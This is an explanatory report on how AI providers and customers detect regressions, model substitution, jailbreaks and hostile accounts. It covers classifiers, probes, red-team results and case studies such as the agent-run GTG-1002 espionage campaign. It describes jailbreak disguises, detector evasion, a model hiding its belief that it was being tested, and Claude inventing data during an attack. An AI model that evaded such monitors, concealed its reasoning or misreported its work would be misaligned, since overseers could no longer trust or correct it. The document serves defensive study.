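The firm needs about 14,700 graded answers from each version to detect a one-point fall in the success rate, from 90 to 89 per cent. A three-point fall, to 87 per cent, needs only about 1,800, because the number required is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the difference. Giving both versions the same questions also reduces the number, because the difficulty of each question cancels out. If one version succeeds and the other fails on 5 per cent of the questions, about 3,900 questions are enough to detect the one-point fall.

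A fault that affects few requests is much harder to find in an average. Anthropic has not published how much worse the misrouted answers were, but if misrouting halved their success rate from 90 to 45 per cent, with 0.8 per cent of requests affected, the overall rate would fall by 0.36 points, to 89.64 per cent. Detecting that drop would take about 111,000 graded answers per version.

If each trace records which type of server answered, the firm can compare the two groups. A drop from 90 to 45 per cent can be detected with about 15 answers from each type, and a random sample of 1,900 requests would contain about 15 misrouted ones. But the grouping has to match the fault. Grouping by region exposes a bad data centre and grouping by model version a bad release, but neither would have isolated requests sent to the wrong type of server within a region.

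Splitting also multiplies false alarms. A firm that checks 100 groups at 5 per cent significance should expect about five per round even when nothing is wrong. Dividing the threshold by 100 corrects for this, and about 30 answers per group would still be enough to detect the halved success rate. Because routing is sticky, 20 answers from one conversation are not independent evidence, so the firm should sample many conversations.

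A firm can tell drift from a regression by running a fixed set of questions on a schedule and comparing the score with live results. If live success falls while the fixed score stays level, users may be asking different things. The fault may also be in a part of the system that the test requests don't reach, as it was in Claude Code.

### Testing a model from outside

Customers can check whether a provider's answers still come from the model it advertises, even though they cannot inspect its servers. A provider might save money by substituting a smaller model or a quantised copy, which stores the model's numbers less precisely.

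*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) describes a way to check whether a service is running the same model as a trusted copy. The tester sends the same prompts to both, collects several answers to each prompt, and counts how often two answers have the same character or token in the same position. If answers match more often within each sample than between the two, the models probably differ. To see how large a gap chance would produce, the tester shuffles the answers between the samples many times. In simulations with 25 prompts and about ten answers to each, the test had a median power of 77.4 per cent against quantised and watermarked models.

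They then tested 31 endpoints (points of access to a particular model) at nine companies selling access to Meta's Llama models in summer 2024. Eleven differed from the versions Meta had published, and each audit cost less than a dollar. One of Perplexity's endpoints differed from the real Llama about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo did. Liang co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. The paper discloses this and says that no provider saw the results before publication.

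A dishonest provider can evade such tests. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, found that when only 20 per cent of answers came from a quantised copy, the same test raised an alarm about 5 per cent of the time, no more often than for an honest provider. Misrouting that affected 0.8 per cent of requests would probably escape it too. Asking a model its name is even less reliable, because a system prompt can dictate the answer. A provider can also recognise well-known benchmark questions and send only those to the real model. Cai and colleagues prefer secure hardware that certifies which model is running. In their trial, it reduced total output by less than 3 per cent under heavy load, but providers must agree to install it.

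*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) describes a cheaper test that needs only one answer per prompt from the service. The test ranks that answer among many from a trusted copy of the model. If the service runs the same model, the ranks should spread evenly from lowest to highest.

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, looked for changes in 189 endpoints by sending each the letter "x" every hour for over four months. They requested one token and recorded the probabilities of the most likely candidates. Because these probabilities fluctuate, they compared averages over consecutive days and counted only jumps at least 12 standard deviations above the endpoint's usual level. An ordinary 5 per cent threshold would have produced more than one false alarm per endpoint per day. They found 37 suspected changes, but the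 true number is unknown because two of the providers they asked declined to give details and two did not reply. Hourly monitoring costs about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1 prices, against $146 for the test by Gao and colleagues, but only 23 per cent of the endpoints they could reach on the marketplace OpenRouter return the probabilities.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that uses prompts for which a model is almost equally likely to begin its answer with either of two words. Even with randomness turned down, the model sometimes gives one and sometimes the other. After a slight change to the model, it gives the same word every time. Over 23 days, the test found lasting changes at 8 of 53 endpoints. One matched a public notice from Together AI, which had replaced one Mistral model with another. A test this sensitive would probably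 have detected the GPT-4o update, but it would also detect harmless updates and could not distinguish them from harmful ones.

A fingerprint test compares a model's answers to chosen questions with those of known models. It can help identify which model is answering, but it doesn't measure whether the answers are good. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used such a test to check eight models at three unofficial resellers that claim to offer well-known models. Eleven of the 24 endpoints failed. At two resellers, the model offered as GPT-5 most resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open model. On endpoints whose real model the researchers knew, the test wrongly flagged 3 per cent of cases where the model was as claimed and missed 5 per cent of substitutions. Separately, some companies have served Claude under another model's name.

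Gemini 2.5 Flash passed the fingerprint test at all three resellers but had the worst results on medical questions. It answered about 37 per cent correctly through the resellers, compared with 84 per cent through Google's own interface. The researchers could not establish the cause. A customer therefore needs to test the quality of answers as well as the model's identity.

### What public status pages report

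Providers also publish status pages, which show whether a service is available, whether requests are failing and whether it is slow. OpenAI's *Codex Github Issues* (2026) is a typical entry. On 22 January, OpenAI reported at 2:21 p.m. that it was investigating, at 2:34 that it had identified elevated errors, at 2:43 that it was monitoring a fix and at 2:55 that the problem was resolved. It labelled the incident "degraded performance", which here referred to failed requests rather than worse answers.

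Headline availability figures can hide even ordinary failures. According to a note with OpenAI's *Elevated error rates for GPT 5.5 in Codex*, availability combines all subscription tiers, models and types of error, so one customer's experience may differ. Averaging hides small faults in quality scores in the same way.

Companies usually report quality problems on a status page only after confirming them by other means. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025) reported the bugs of that summer, but the misrouting had begun a month before the entry opened. On 9 September, Willison (2025) quoted the entry's statement that the bug had affected "a small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests. Anthropic disclosed the much higher peak percentage only in its later postmortem.

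Availability, errors and delay are also poor indicators of security, because an attack like the one on Maya's assistant can succeed without making any of them worse.

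## Classifiers that read live conversations for attacks

An attack that leaves speed and error rates unchanged may still be visible in the text of the conversation, so providers run classifiers on live traffic. Some of these can stop an answer while the model is still writing it. Anthropic has described one such system in detail. It guards Claude against jailbreaks meant to get help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

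The first version, described by Sharma, Tong and colleagues in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), used one classifier to read the user's prompt and another to read the model's answer as it appeared. Both learned from synthetic examples based on a "constitution", a set of plain-language rules about what the model may and may not help with. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* gives the example that Claude should help with college chemistry homework but not with making the most tightly restricted toxic chemicals. In automated tests, the classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86 to 4.4 per cent. They also raised computing costs by 23.7 per cent and the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, although Anthropic noted that the rise in refusals was not statistically significant.

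### Reading a question together with its answer

When two classifiers each read half of a conversation, both can miss harm that is only clear from the two halves together. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that in later tests, attackers could scatter a harmful request among harmless material or have the model answer in coded language. For example, "Bring the umbrellas at nine" looks innocent without the earlier message defining "umbrellas".

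These disguises make the model less useful to the attacker. On very hard science questions, Claude Opus 4 answered 74 per cent correctly in normal use, 49 per cent under one jailbreak and 32 per cent under another. The gap between the two jailbreaks is worrying because it suggests that an attacker could find a disguise that lowers accuracy even less.

Anthropic's remedy was an exchange classifier, which checks the prompt first, then checks the answer in the context of the prompt every few tokens as the model writes it. The existing input classifier could do this without special training. But it was larger than the output classifier it replaced, so the new arrangement took 50 per cent more compute than running separate input and output classifiers.

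### A cheap check on everything and a stronger check on a few

To reduce compute, Anthropic built a cascade in which a lightweight classifier reads every exchange and a more accurate one reads only those that the first flags. The first classifier can be oversensitive because a flag leads to a second check rather than a refusal.

In the first cascade, the first-stage classifier used about a third as much compute as the stronger one and passed about 10 per cent of exchanges on to it. If the stronger classifier uses one unit of compute per exchange, checking 100 exchanges takes 33 units for the first stage and 10 for the second, or 43 instead of 100. The first stage accounts for 77 per cent of those 43 units, so any large further saving had to come from there.

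Anthropic therefore replaced the first classifier with a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity instead of its text. In the final system, the probe scores every exchange and sends about 5.5 per cent of exchanges to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. The system then decides whether to stop the answer using a weighted sum, 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's. For example, if positive scores indicate harm, a probe score of 2 and a classifier score of −3 give 1.10 − 1.35 = −0.25. With a threshold of zero, the answer would continue. Anthropic estimates that the system would add about 1 per cent to the cost of running Claude Opus 4.

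### How a probe works

A language model processes each token in a series of layers, and every layer produces a list of thousands of numbers, called activations. A linear probe multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results to get a score. Engineers run labelled conversations through the model and adjust the probe's weights until harmful conversations score high and harmless ones score low.

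Probes add little computation because they reuse activations the model already computes. In an example from Cunningham and colleagues, a probe on all layers of an open model with 27 billion parameters (the numbers fixed in training) needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token, or 21,000 times as many.

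A probe that scores every token could stop an answer because of one odd word. To prevent this, Anthropic averages the scores over 16 consecutive tokens during training and keeps a running average in live use.

Another difficulty is that each label covers a whole conversation, but the harm may begin halfway through. Suppose two conversations open with the same harmless homework question and only one turns dangerous. Ordinary training would push the probe to rate the shared opening as 50 per cent likely to be harmful. Anthropic's method gives more weight to the positions where the probe's score is highest, so the opening has little effect on training, but a confident false alarm in a harmless conversation still carries a heavy penalty.

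On about 7,000 recorded jailbreak attempts, the best probe let through a harmful answer about 1.4 per cent of the time, nearly matching the Haiku classifier, but it flagged more legitimate scientific questions. The probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes, and combining them stopped more attacks than either did alone. That comparison slightly favours the combination, because the researchers chose how to weight the two using the same data they used to measure the result, though equal weights did almost as well.

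Anthropic argues that attackers find it much harder to manipulate a model's internal activity than its output. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond AUROC* that it is still possible, citing earlier experiments in which attackers who knew that a detector was reading this activity optimised their inputs to evade the detector.

### What the red teaming found

Anthropic paid outside testers to break each version. A tester received eight questions about weapons and had to find a single method that would make the guarded model answer them. For each question, a language model wrote a checklist based on what an unguarded model would reveal. An answer counted as a success if its checklist score was at least half the unguarded model's. A method that succeeded on more than five of the eight questions counted as a "high-risk vulnerability". The top reward was between $25,000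 and $35,000, depending on the campaign.

| System | Computing cost (original pair = 100) | Live requests refused | Red-team attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 695,000 | 13 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 226,000 | 2 |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 27.8 | 0.036% | 569,000 | 5 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 0.050% | 198,000 | 1 |

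Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system. They found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to find, and no method that worked on all eight questions.

The final system clearly costs less than the original pair, but the security gain is less certain because testers found so few vulnerabilities. Even if both were equally easy to break and every attempt had the same chance of success, testers would have found at most one vulnerability in the final system about 12 per cent of the time. The contests also differed, because Anthropic changed four of the eight questions and the rewards along the way, and the systems guarded different versions of Claude.

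Test results also depend heavily on who is testing. Bounty hunters found no method that worked on all eight questions against the two-classifier cascade, but experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and considerable effort.

Cunningham and colleagues found that bugs in the software surrounding the classifiers could also create effective jailbreaks, so they recommend testing the whole system from end to end. Even a perfect classifier will miss attacks if a configuration error keeps some conversations from reaching it.

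The 0.05 per cent refusal rate comes from a shadow deployment, in which a classifier scores live traffic without blocking anything. The deployment covered requests to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. Anthropic calls this an 87 per cent drop, which is correct relative to the 2025 prototype's 0.38 per cent. The drop is about a third relative to the later version of the original pair in the table. Both intermediate systems refused fewer requests than the final one.

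### Why most alerts can be false

At a rate of 0.05 per cent, the system would refuse 5,000 of every 10 million requests. Whether that is a good result depends on how many of the 5,000 were attacks. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that a detector flags, and precision is the share of flagged cases that are real attacks. The two are easy to confuse, but when attacks are rare, a detector can have a very low false positive rate and still have very low precision.

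Suppose 100 of 10 million conversations are attacks. A detector catches 95 per cent of the attacks and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the other conversations. A second check then keeps 95 per cent of the true alerts and 1 per cent of the false ones.

| | Attacks | Harmless conversations | Share that are attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All traffic | 100 | 9,999,900 | 0.001% |
| Flagged by the first check | 95 | about 10,000 | about 1% |
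| Kept by the second check | about 90 | about 100 | about 47% |

After the first check, only about 1 in 100 alerts is a real attack. The second check raises that to about 47 in 100 but misses about five more of every 100 attacks, so the two checks together catch 90 per cent of attacks.

These numbers are invented, and the result depends on three assumptions. The first is that attacks are this rare. With 1,000 attacks instead of 100, the final precision would be 90 per cent, and with 10 it would be 8 per cent. The second is that both detectors perform as well on live traffic as they did in tests. The third, and probably the weakest, is that the second check can dismiss 99 per cent of the false alerts. Those 10,000 conversations are the harmless ones that look most like attacks, so they are harder to judge than ordinary traffic. If the second check kept 10 per cent of them, precision would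 fall to about 8 per cent. Two checks that make the same mistakes would do badly here, which is another reason to pair a probe with a classifier that makes different ones.

How much precision a firm needs depends on what an alert triggers. If a classifier blocks a harmless question, the user can usually rephrase it. Wrongly suspending a customer's account does more damage, so firms have people investigate first, and those people can read only a limited number of alerts.

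### Google's probes for Gemini

Google DeepMind uses probes in Gemini to catch requests for help with cyberattacks, and *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the research behind them. These probes read only what the user sends, whereas Anthropic's also read the model's answer. Requests about cyberattacks are hard to classify because defenders ask much the same questions as attackers. A student may ask how hackers broke into the credit bureau Equifax in 2017, and a programmer may ask for help finding vulnerabilities in their own code.

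The main obstacle was prompt length. Gemini accepts prompts of about a million tokens, but training a probe on such prompts cost 22 times as much as training it on short ones. Probes trained only on short prompts often failed on long ones. The simplest kind of probe averages its score over all tokens. If 20 tokens in a 100-token prompt score 10 and the rest score 0, the average is 2. In a 900,000-token prompt, the same 20 tokens give an average of about 0.0002. In tests, this probe missed 99 per cent of the attacks in long prompts.

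Using only the highest-scoring tokens solves that problem but causes false alarms, because a few of 900,000 harmless tokens will probably score high by chance. One probe of this type caught every long attack but also flagged 82 per cent of the harmless long prompts. As a compromise, the researchers averaged the scores within each run of ten tokens and used the highest average. This method missed 3 per cent of the long attacks and flagged 1.2 per cent of the harmless long prompts.

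They also built a cascade, which differs from Anthropic's in that the probe alone classifies clear cases, whether harmful or harmless, and passes only the uncertain ones to a language model. A very high score can therefore block a request without a second check. When the probe sent 8 per cent of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the pair had a lower error rate than either the probe or Flash alone. With another setting, the cascade still beat Flash at about a fiftieth of the cost, though the margins of error are wide.

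To choose the thresholds, Kramár and colleagues weighted each kind of mistake by how bad they judged it to be: 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for false alarms on harmless security questions. Harmless security questions are therefore much more likely to be refused than ordinary requests. With these weights, the chosen probe had an overall error of 2.6 per cent, but it missed 26 per cent of attacks that built up over several turns and 42 per cent of those that another model had disguised as stories. The researchers add that their methods do little against attackers who adapt to the defence.

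### When a good average score misleads

Researchers often summarise a detector's performance with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless prompt. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Tehabsim and colleagues tested how well AUROC predicts performance in use. They ran four detectors that read a model's internal activity on four open models, using twelve families of published jailbreaks.

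One detector, MTK, had an AUROC of 0.918 for one family of attacks on Meta's Llama 3, but it caught only 0.2 per cent of those attacks when its threshold was set to flag 5 per cent of harmless prompts. This can happen when many harmless prompts score lower than the attacks but a few score higher. If every attack scored higher than 92 per cent of harmless prompts and lower than the other 8 per cent, the AUROC would be 0.92, but a threshold that flagged only the top 5 per cent of harmless prompts would miss every attack.

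A small change in the threshold can therefore greatly change how many attacks a detector catches. On Llama 2, MTK caught 11 per cent of attacks in the same family when it flagged 5.4 per cent of harmless prompts, and all of them when it flagged 7.6 per cent. Either rate of false alerts would usually be too high for a live service. A rate of 1 per cent would still mean 100,000 false alerts in 10 million conversations, and at that rate none of the four detectors caught more than 42 per cent of attacks on average across the families.

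The threshold also depends on the harmless prompts used to set it. The researchers first used 200 tidy, curated instructions and aimed for a false positive rate of 5 per cent. On real people's chatbot prompts, which are messier and tended to score higher, MTK's rate was between 12 and 27 per cent, depending on the model. Setting the threshold on real prompts brought the rate back to about 5 per cent, but average detection on Llama 2 fell from 97 to 57 per cent, because much of the earlier success had come from a threshold that was too low for real traffic.

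These results come from fairly small, older open models and do not show how Anthropic's or Google's systems perform. Cunningham and colleagues also avoided this problem. They calibrated their earlier classifiers to refuse 0.1 per cent of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, and the classifiers then refused between 0.036 and 0.073 per cent of Anthropic's live traffic. Tehabsim and colleagues recommend reporting the false positive rate on realistic traffic and the detection rate for each family of attacks. A firm that does so can see which attacks need a different detector. For example, a simple check for improbable strings of text caught every attack in the family that MTK missed on Llama 3, though it did poorly against fluent prose.

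### Turning a new attack into training data

When testers or investigators find a new jailbreak, the provider can use it to improve the classifier. If the constitution does not cover the attack's subject, staff first add a rule. They then generate many variations of the attack, along with harmless conversations that resemble them, and retrain the classifier on both. Sharma and colleagues consider the ease of updating the rules a main advantage of their approach.

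The updated classifier needs testing on attacks it has not learned from. Cunningham and colleagues tested their probes only on attempts by people whose work was not in the training data. This is a stricter test than holding back a random sample of attempts, because one person's attempts tend to resemble each other.

The provider also has to retest the old attacks. MTK judges a prompt by comparing it with stored examples, half of them malicious. Tehabsim and colleagues replaced a quarter of the malicious examples with samples of an attack it kept missing. On Llama 3, detection of that attack rose from 0.2 to 100 per cent, while average detection of the other eleven attack families fell from 79 to 73 per cent. On Mistral, the same change lowered detection of that attack from 44 to 32 per cent and of the others from 47 to about 10 per cent. Retraining a classifier may have smaller effects, but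 a provider can't know without testing every family again.

Thresholds need resetting even without a new attack, because ordinary traffic changes. The provider scores a recent sample of harmless requests and sets the threshold so that only the permitted share exceeds it. The smaller that share, the larger the sample needs to be. If the permitted share is 0.1 per cent, only about 10 of 10,000 requests will exceed the threshold, and chance alone changes that count by about a third. With a sample of 100,000, the variation falls to about a tenth of the count.

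Live requests don't come labelled as harmless or harmful. If the share of flagged requests doubles in a week, the cause may be chemistry students preparing for exams or a wave of attacks. Raising the flagging threshold would help the students, but it would help the attackers if they caused the increase. Someone should read a sample of the flagged requests before changing anything.

### Attacks spread over many conversations or accounts

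A classifier that reads one conversation at a time can miss a harmful task split across several accounts, since each part may look innocent. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that connects the parts in live traffic. The monitor gives each request an ordinary suspicion score, converts the request to an embedding and assigns it to the most similar group of earlier requests from all users. Comparing a new request with a summary of each group is much faster than comparing it with every past conversation. When several moderately suspicious requests from different sessions are in the same group, a language model reads them together and decides whether to allow the latest one.

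The researchers hid simulated attacks on computer systems among harmless conversations and counted an attack as caught if the monitor blocked any part of it. With 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one, the monitor caught 66 per cent of attacks at a false positive rate of 1.5 per cent, compared with 55 per cent for a standard monitor at the same rate. About 99 per cent of requests had almost no extra delay.

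The monitor also helped against ordinary jailbreaks. During two months of red teaming, six testers kept trying variations of their own earlier attempts under new user names, and the monitor could connect these attempts.

A classifier with a false positive rate of 1.5 per cent would wrongly refuse 150,000 conversations in every 10 million, so a large provider would need stricter thresholds or a further check before acting. Linking conversations helps less as harmless traffic grows, and it does not stop every determined attacker. It also requires the provider to keep conversations long enough to compare them, which is why Anthropic has a 30-day storage rule.

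### Translating internal activity into text

A probe produces only a score for the kind of harm its developers trained it to detect. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to turn activations into readable sentences. One language model writes a description of an activation, and another tries to reconstruct the original numbers from the description alone. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, so the description has to contain real information about the activation. Training does not directly reward truth or readability, so the researchers checked their findings by other methods. When they examined Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions indicated that the model sometimes believed it was being tested but did not say so.

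Models are doing more of their reasoning without writing it down, which leaves less for text-only monitors to read and makes better monitors of internal activity more urgent. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. Lindsey's team is mainly concerned with misbehaviour by the model itself, such as trying to cover up a forbidden action, which a classifier trained on users' jailbreaks may not recognise.

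## Investigating hostile accounts on AI services

A classifier can block a dangerous answer without revealing who asked for it or what else that person has been doing. Providers therefore employ investigators who examine an account's history, try to identify who is behind it and decide how to respond. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analyses this work at Anthropic, covering 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026.

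### From a flag to a ban

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* divides the process into six steps: detect, investigate, attribute, disrupt, strengthen and share.

Many cases start with an automated flag, but some start with information from outside the AI company. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes North Korean workers who used Claude to get and keep remote jobs under false pretences. Anthropic found their accounts through public reporting, then found more by exchanging information privately with partners. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes an account that produced Russian propaganda for a radio station in the Central African Republic. The research group All Eyes on Wagner had tipped off Anthropic.

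An investigator then reconstructs what the user was trying to do. Single requests can be misleading, so OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) recommends looking at patterns of behaviour. Evidence from outside the chat also helps. In one of Anthropic's cases, about 70 news websites looked independent but shared the same hosting, and investigators traced them all to one Claude account. The provider may still see only part of an operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) warns that attackers sometimes use different companies' models for different stages of their work.

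Attribution means working out who is responsible. Anthropic gives each group a label beginning with GTG, for "generative threat group", so that it can track groups whose members it can't name. Anthropic linked one group, GTG-20006, to Russian state espionage because of its members' language, targets and methods, which matched public reporting on a group known as Midnight Blizzard. Investigators used to treat technical skill as another clue, since only well-funded teams could run complex operations. Anthropic now considers skill unreliable evidence, because AI lets one person do work that once took a team.

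The company then bans the accounts, but a ban works poorly against someone using another person's access. In spring 2026, a lone French-speaking activist attacked European political organisations for a month using only stolen access keys, and mixed the attack traffic with the real owners' traffic. An investigator has to separate the attacker's activity from the owner's, and cancelling the key also cuts off the owner.

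Finally, investigators share what they have learned. After a 2025 extortion campaign that may have affected at least 17 organisations, Anthropic began building a classifier for such activity and a second detection method. It also sent partners technical indicators, traces such as internet addresses that help them recognise the same attacker.

### How the study turned accounts into numbers

Guru and colleagues chose accounts whose activity Anthropic had documented in enough detail to classify, rather than a random sample. These were only some of the accounts Anthropic banned for cyber activity that year, and the study does not give the total.

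For each account, they wrote a summary, extracted the methods it described and matched them to ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' behaviour run by the American non-profit MITRE. ATT&CK groups behaviour into 14 tactics, which are goals such as getting into a network or stealing data, and lists techniques for achieving each one. The 832 accounts produced 13,873 observations, covering 482 techniques and all 14 tactics.

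The total works out to about 17 observations per account. The median account used 16 different techniques, so each technique seems to be counted once per account, however often the account used it. The total therefore measures the variety of techniques more than the volume of attacks.

Most of these users wanted help preparing an attack. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) reports that 560 accounts (67 per cent) used Claude to write malware. Only 54 (6.5 per cent) used it for lateral movement, or getting from one compromised computer to others in the same network.

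### Why the risk score adds its parts

Guru and colleagues rated each account from 0 to 100 with a measure they call the AI Risk Enablement Score, or ARiES. It has three parts:

- **Threat, up to 35 points.** This covers how clearly the user intends harm, how skilled they are and how they try to avoid detection. Claude itself grades their skill from their prompts and use of tools.
- **Vulnerability, up to 35 points.** Here the word means how much the model could help with the requested harm. An interface that makes it easy to automate actions, such as Claude Code, earns more points.
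- **Impact, up to 30 points.** This combines scores from safety classifiers with investigators' judgement of the actual or potential damage.

Traditional formulas for cyber risk multiply threat, vulnerability and impact, because an attack that lacks any one of them should fail. Guru and colleagues add them because they want to find accounts that deserve attention, even when one part is missing or unclear. The invented accounts and points below illustrate the difference. The product uses each part divided by its maximum.

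| Illustrative account | Threat | Vulnerability | Impact | Sum | Product, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A criminal builds working malware but has no known victim | 30 | 28 | 0 | 58 | 0 |
| A beginner accidentally creates a self-spreading attack program | 0 | 30 | 15 | 45 | 0 |
| A user is moderately worrying in every respect | 14 | 14 | 12 | 40 | 6.4 |

Adding the factors ranks the criminal first. Multiplying them would give only the third account a risk score above zero, so an investigator who relied on that score would ignore the criminal until someone got hurt.

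A sum is harder to interpret, however. A score of 45 could describe the careless beginner above or a determined criminal who has achieved little, and the two call for different responses. Guru and colleagues say the score does not predict whether an attack will succeed. They also do not compare scores with the losses of actual victims, so the score is best used to set priorities.

### The rise from 33 to 56 per cent

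The share of accounts scored as medium risk or higher rose from 33 per cent in the first six months to 56 per cent in the second. If the accounts were divided evenly between the two periods, the standard error of the difference would be about three percentage points, so the 23-point rise is far too large to be due to chance.

Better detection is a more serious alternative explanation, and Guru and colleagues accept that it may have contributed. Suppose that each period has 1,000 higher-risk accounts and 2,000 lower-risk ones. At first, investigators document 10 per cent of each kind, or 100 and 200 accounts, so a third of their sample is higher-risk. Then a new detector helps them document 25 per cent of the higher-risk accounts and still 10 per cent of the others, or 250 and 200 accounts, so 56 per cent of their sample is higher-risk. In this invented example, the higher-risk share rises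 as it did in the published data, even though the attackers have not changed.

The scoring could add to the effect, because the vulnerability part reflects how much the model can help. The same request might therefore score higher after Anthropic releases a stronger model. The rise also depends on where medium risk begins. If scores followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of ten points, raising the average by only about six points would move the share from 33 to 56 per cent.

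Two changes that do not depend on the score suggest a real shift towards using AI later in attacks. Between the two periods, use of Claude to find accounts inside a compromised network rose by 8.9 per cent, while its use for phishing, which usually comes earlier in an attack, fell by 8.6 per cent. But both changes are modest, and the most common techniques hardly changed. Better detection could also have affected the figures, since a detector that catches more intruders will find more people working inside networks.

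A sample chosen for the quality of its documentation cannot support the study's further conclusion that the number of people using AI for cyber operations is growing. Showing growth would require at least the total number of bans in each period and some estimate of how many attackers went undetected.

### Why counting techniques says little about risk

Security teams have often judged attackers partly by how many techniques they use, since learning each one took time. Among the 832 accounts, the correlation between the number of techniques and the risk score was only 0.27, so the number of techniques explained about 7 per cent of the variation in scores. The least skilled users averaged about 16 techniques and the most skilled about 20, and several low-risk accounts used more than 30.

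One reason is that a model can supply techniques its user never learned. Another is that a simple count gives every technique the same weight, so disguising a file adds as much to the count as moving through a hospital's network. The 54 accounts that used Claude for lateral movement had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole sample, and no other technique was as good a predictor.

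The way the sample was chosen may also make the correlation between breadth and risk look weaker than it is among all hostile accounts. An account that used only two techniques gives an investigator little to document, so it would probably enter the study only if it did something serious, while one that used many techniques could enter with fairly minor offences.

The same problem may affect the finding that the choice of interface did not matter. The score adds points for using Claude Code or direct programmatic access, yet users of the ordinary chat window had similar overall risk. Either those extra points are few, or the chat users in the sample scored higher in other respects.

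The technical-skill grade was also a weak predictor. Its correlation with the rest of the score was 0.28, and removing it barely changed the ranking of accounts. A mistake by Claude in grading skill would therefore rarely affect which accounts came first.

ATT&CK is limited in a different way because it lists actions separately. One person might ask Claude for three scripts over a month and run each by hand against a single company. Another might set up an agent that performs the same three actions against 20 companies overnight and decides for itself what to try next. Both accounts would have the same three entries. All 13,873 observations fitted ATT&CK, but it had no entry for an AI system that links the stages of an attack, changes its plan as it goes or acts without a person's approval.

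Guru and colleagues want MITRE to add categories for such behaviour, and Anthropic is discussing this with the organisation. Victims may find the new categories hard to use. A company under attack may notice that commands are arriving on its computers unusually fast, but it often can't tell whether a person or an AI agent chose them. The AI provider can see the instructions behind the commands, so the categories would be most useful if providers shared what they found.

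### GTG-1002, an espionage campaign run largely by an agent

The number of techniques an attacker uses can be a poor measure of the risk they pose. GTG-1002, the group behind a campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025, used 30 techniques across 13 tactics. Dozens of medium-risk accounts used similar numbers, but GTG-1002 had the maximum risk score of 100. It broke into government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries.

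The attack differed from others in the software its operators built around Claude Code. People chose the goals, and the agent explored networks, decided what to examine next, collected credentials and sorted the stolen material. It adapted when it encountered unexpected systems. A person still directed the final download of data.

According to the November report, Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in mid-September 2025 and spent about ten days tracing the campaign, banning accounts as it found them. The operators had told Claude that it was helping a legitimate security firm test its defences. They had also split the work into small tasks, so investigators had to look at the whole sequence of tasks.

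Guru and colleagues say that Anthropic is now extending its classifiers and probes to the techniques most common among high-scoring accounts, and developing signals for behaviour that ATT&CK does not cover, such as long series of actions without human input. On its most capable models, Anthropic now blocks some requests immediately, including those for ransomware or mass data theft. Security professionals who need such help for defence can apply for access through a verification programme. The study gives no detection rates from before and after these changes, so it does not show how much they help.

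Security researchers criticised the November report. Kevin Beaumont complained that it contained no technical indicators, so other defenders could not search their own records for the group or check the story. Dan Tentler doubted that attackers could get such reliable work out of models that often frustrated everyone else. The report partly supported that doubt. It said that Claude had overstated its findings and sometimes invented data, and described this as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

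Anthropic soon corrected the report's description of the request rate from thousands of requests per second to thousands of requests, often several per second. The report did not include indicators, which Anthropic says its practice is to share with partners in government and industry. Sharing them this way can help defenders, but it does not let the public check the claims. The September 2026 report publishes indicators for several groups, but these do not help verify the GTG-1002 campaign.

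### GTG-10007 and its automated search for software flaws

One case in the September 2026 report concerns GTG-10007, a group of Chinese-speaking operators who were probably based in Changsha. Anthropic identified two of them as computing undergraduates at a university in Hunan. It calls their work a sustained espionage operation. The published evidence of their identities is fairly specific, but it does not establish that a government directed them.

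Investigators noticed that several projects ran in parallel and shared tools, and that saved records allowed each session to continue where the last had stopped. Some work continued while the operators were away. One project searched network appliances, such as routers and firewalls, for unknown flaws and identified more than a dozen possible ones in a month. Some of these may not be real, because an AI system can report a flaw that does not exist. Separate research on a major security product found several flaws that the group confirmed in its own laboratory.

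The group targeted about fifty organisations, but the report describes it gaining access to only a few, including an education company and a retailer. The report says the operators worked hands-on only against victims in China, but it also says the group obtained citizens' records from a government agency in Southeast Asia. Automated work might explain the discrepancy, but the report does not say so.

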